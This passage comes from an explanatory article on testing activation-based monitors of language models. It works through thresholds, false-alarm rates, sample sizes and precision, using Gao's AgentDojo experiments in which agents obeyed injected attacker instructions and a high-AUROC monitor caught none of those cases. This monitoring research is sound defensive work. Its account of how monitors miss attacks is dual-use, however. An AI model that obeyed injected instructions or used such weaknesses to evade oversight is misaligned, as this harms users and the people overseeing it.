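One monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. Gao had set its threshold in advance to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, and at that threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. This is possible because most harmful attempts can score higher than most harmless ones even if a few harmless ones score highest.

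The thresholds were meant to allow 10% false alarms, but Gao's main activation monitor raised false alarms in 18.7% of the 75 cases with harmless attempts, and a monitor that combined activations with text did so in 20.0%.

Gao counted by case because repeated attempts create more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless attempts, and the attempts are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of cases with ten harmless attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A monitor that checks every reply in a long conversation has the same problem.

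A developer also needs enough harmless cases to set a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m of them. If more than 5% of all harmless cases actually score above it, then all m cases must have come from the lower-scoring 95%. The probability of that is at most 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that it hasn't happened, the developer needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

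That means 59 harmless cases for a 5% threshold, 29 for a 10% threshold and 299 for a 1% threshold. Another of Gao's experiments, with an agent that used a web browser, had only 23 harmless cases. These were too few to support a threshold, so Gao set none for the activation monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.87.

The cases have to be independent, so twenty rewordings of one request for lyrics count as a single case. They also have to resemble the cases the monitor will be used on later. Gao had 100 harmless cases for setting the 10% threshold on AgentDojo, which was more than enough, and attributes the 18.7% to those cases differing from the test cases. The same problem could affect an election monitor if its developer sets the threshold in spring and voters' questions change by October.

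Gao's AgentDojo results concern agents that receive injected instructions, so they are relevant here only to the method of testing, not as evidence of how well monitors detect misinformation, infringement or privacy breaches. The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose one request in 1,000 is a violation, and a monitor flags 65% of violations and 5% of harmless requests. In 100,000 requests, it flags 65 of the 100 violations and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless requests:

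share of alarms that are correct = 65 / (65 + 4,995) ≈ 1.3%

In the lyrics example, the best possible detector had the same two rates, but 30% of the agencies had no licence, so 195 of its 230 alarms (85%) were correct. A developer who tests a monitor on data with so many violations should recalculate the share of correct alarms for real traffic.

If one request in 1,000 is a violation and the monitor catches 65% of violations, at least half its alarms will be correct only if it flags no more than about 0.065% of harmless requests. Confirming a false-alarm rate that low would take roughly 4,600 independent harmless cases.

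At 1.3% precision, the monitor raises about 78 alarms for each violation it finds. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick search of a licence registry.

### What to report

A developer should state which kind of dependence the test covered: the text itself, a fact the model may have learned, a fact it can't have learned, or the context of use. Otherwise, a figure like the AUROC of 0.92 in the lyrics example could mislead readers.

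The developer should also report how well a classifier does with the text alone. Some research on whether a text was in a model's training data already makes this comparison. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), simple methods that never used the model did better than existing tests. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore counts only accuracy above such a baseline as a real signal.

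The comparison should use the threshold at which the monitor will run. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, Gao found that adding activations to a word-based classifier raised the AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.96, but raised the share of high-stakes cases caught at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. The text classifier should also be strong. On AgentDojo, where the classifier included predictions from a larger language model, adding activations didn't help at either threshold.

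Finally, results should be reported separately for each type of error. If a single probe had the AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues found on LLaMA-3-8B, 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones, its combined AUROC would be 0.89, because the model made about five times as many unassociated errors. A reader could not tell from that figure that the probe was poor at detecting false claims about well-known people. Outdated facts need their own figure, and a copyright monitor needs separate results for lyrics the model recites and lyrics the user pastes in.
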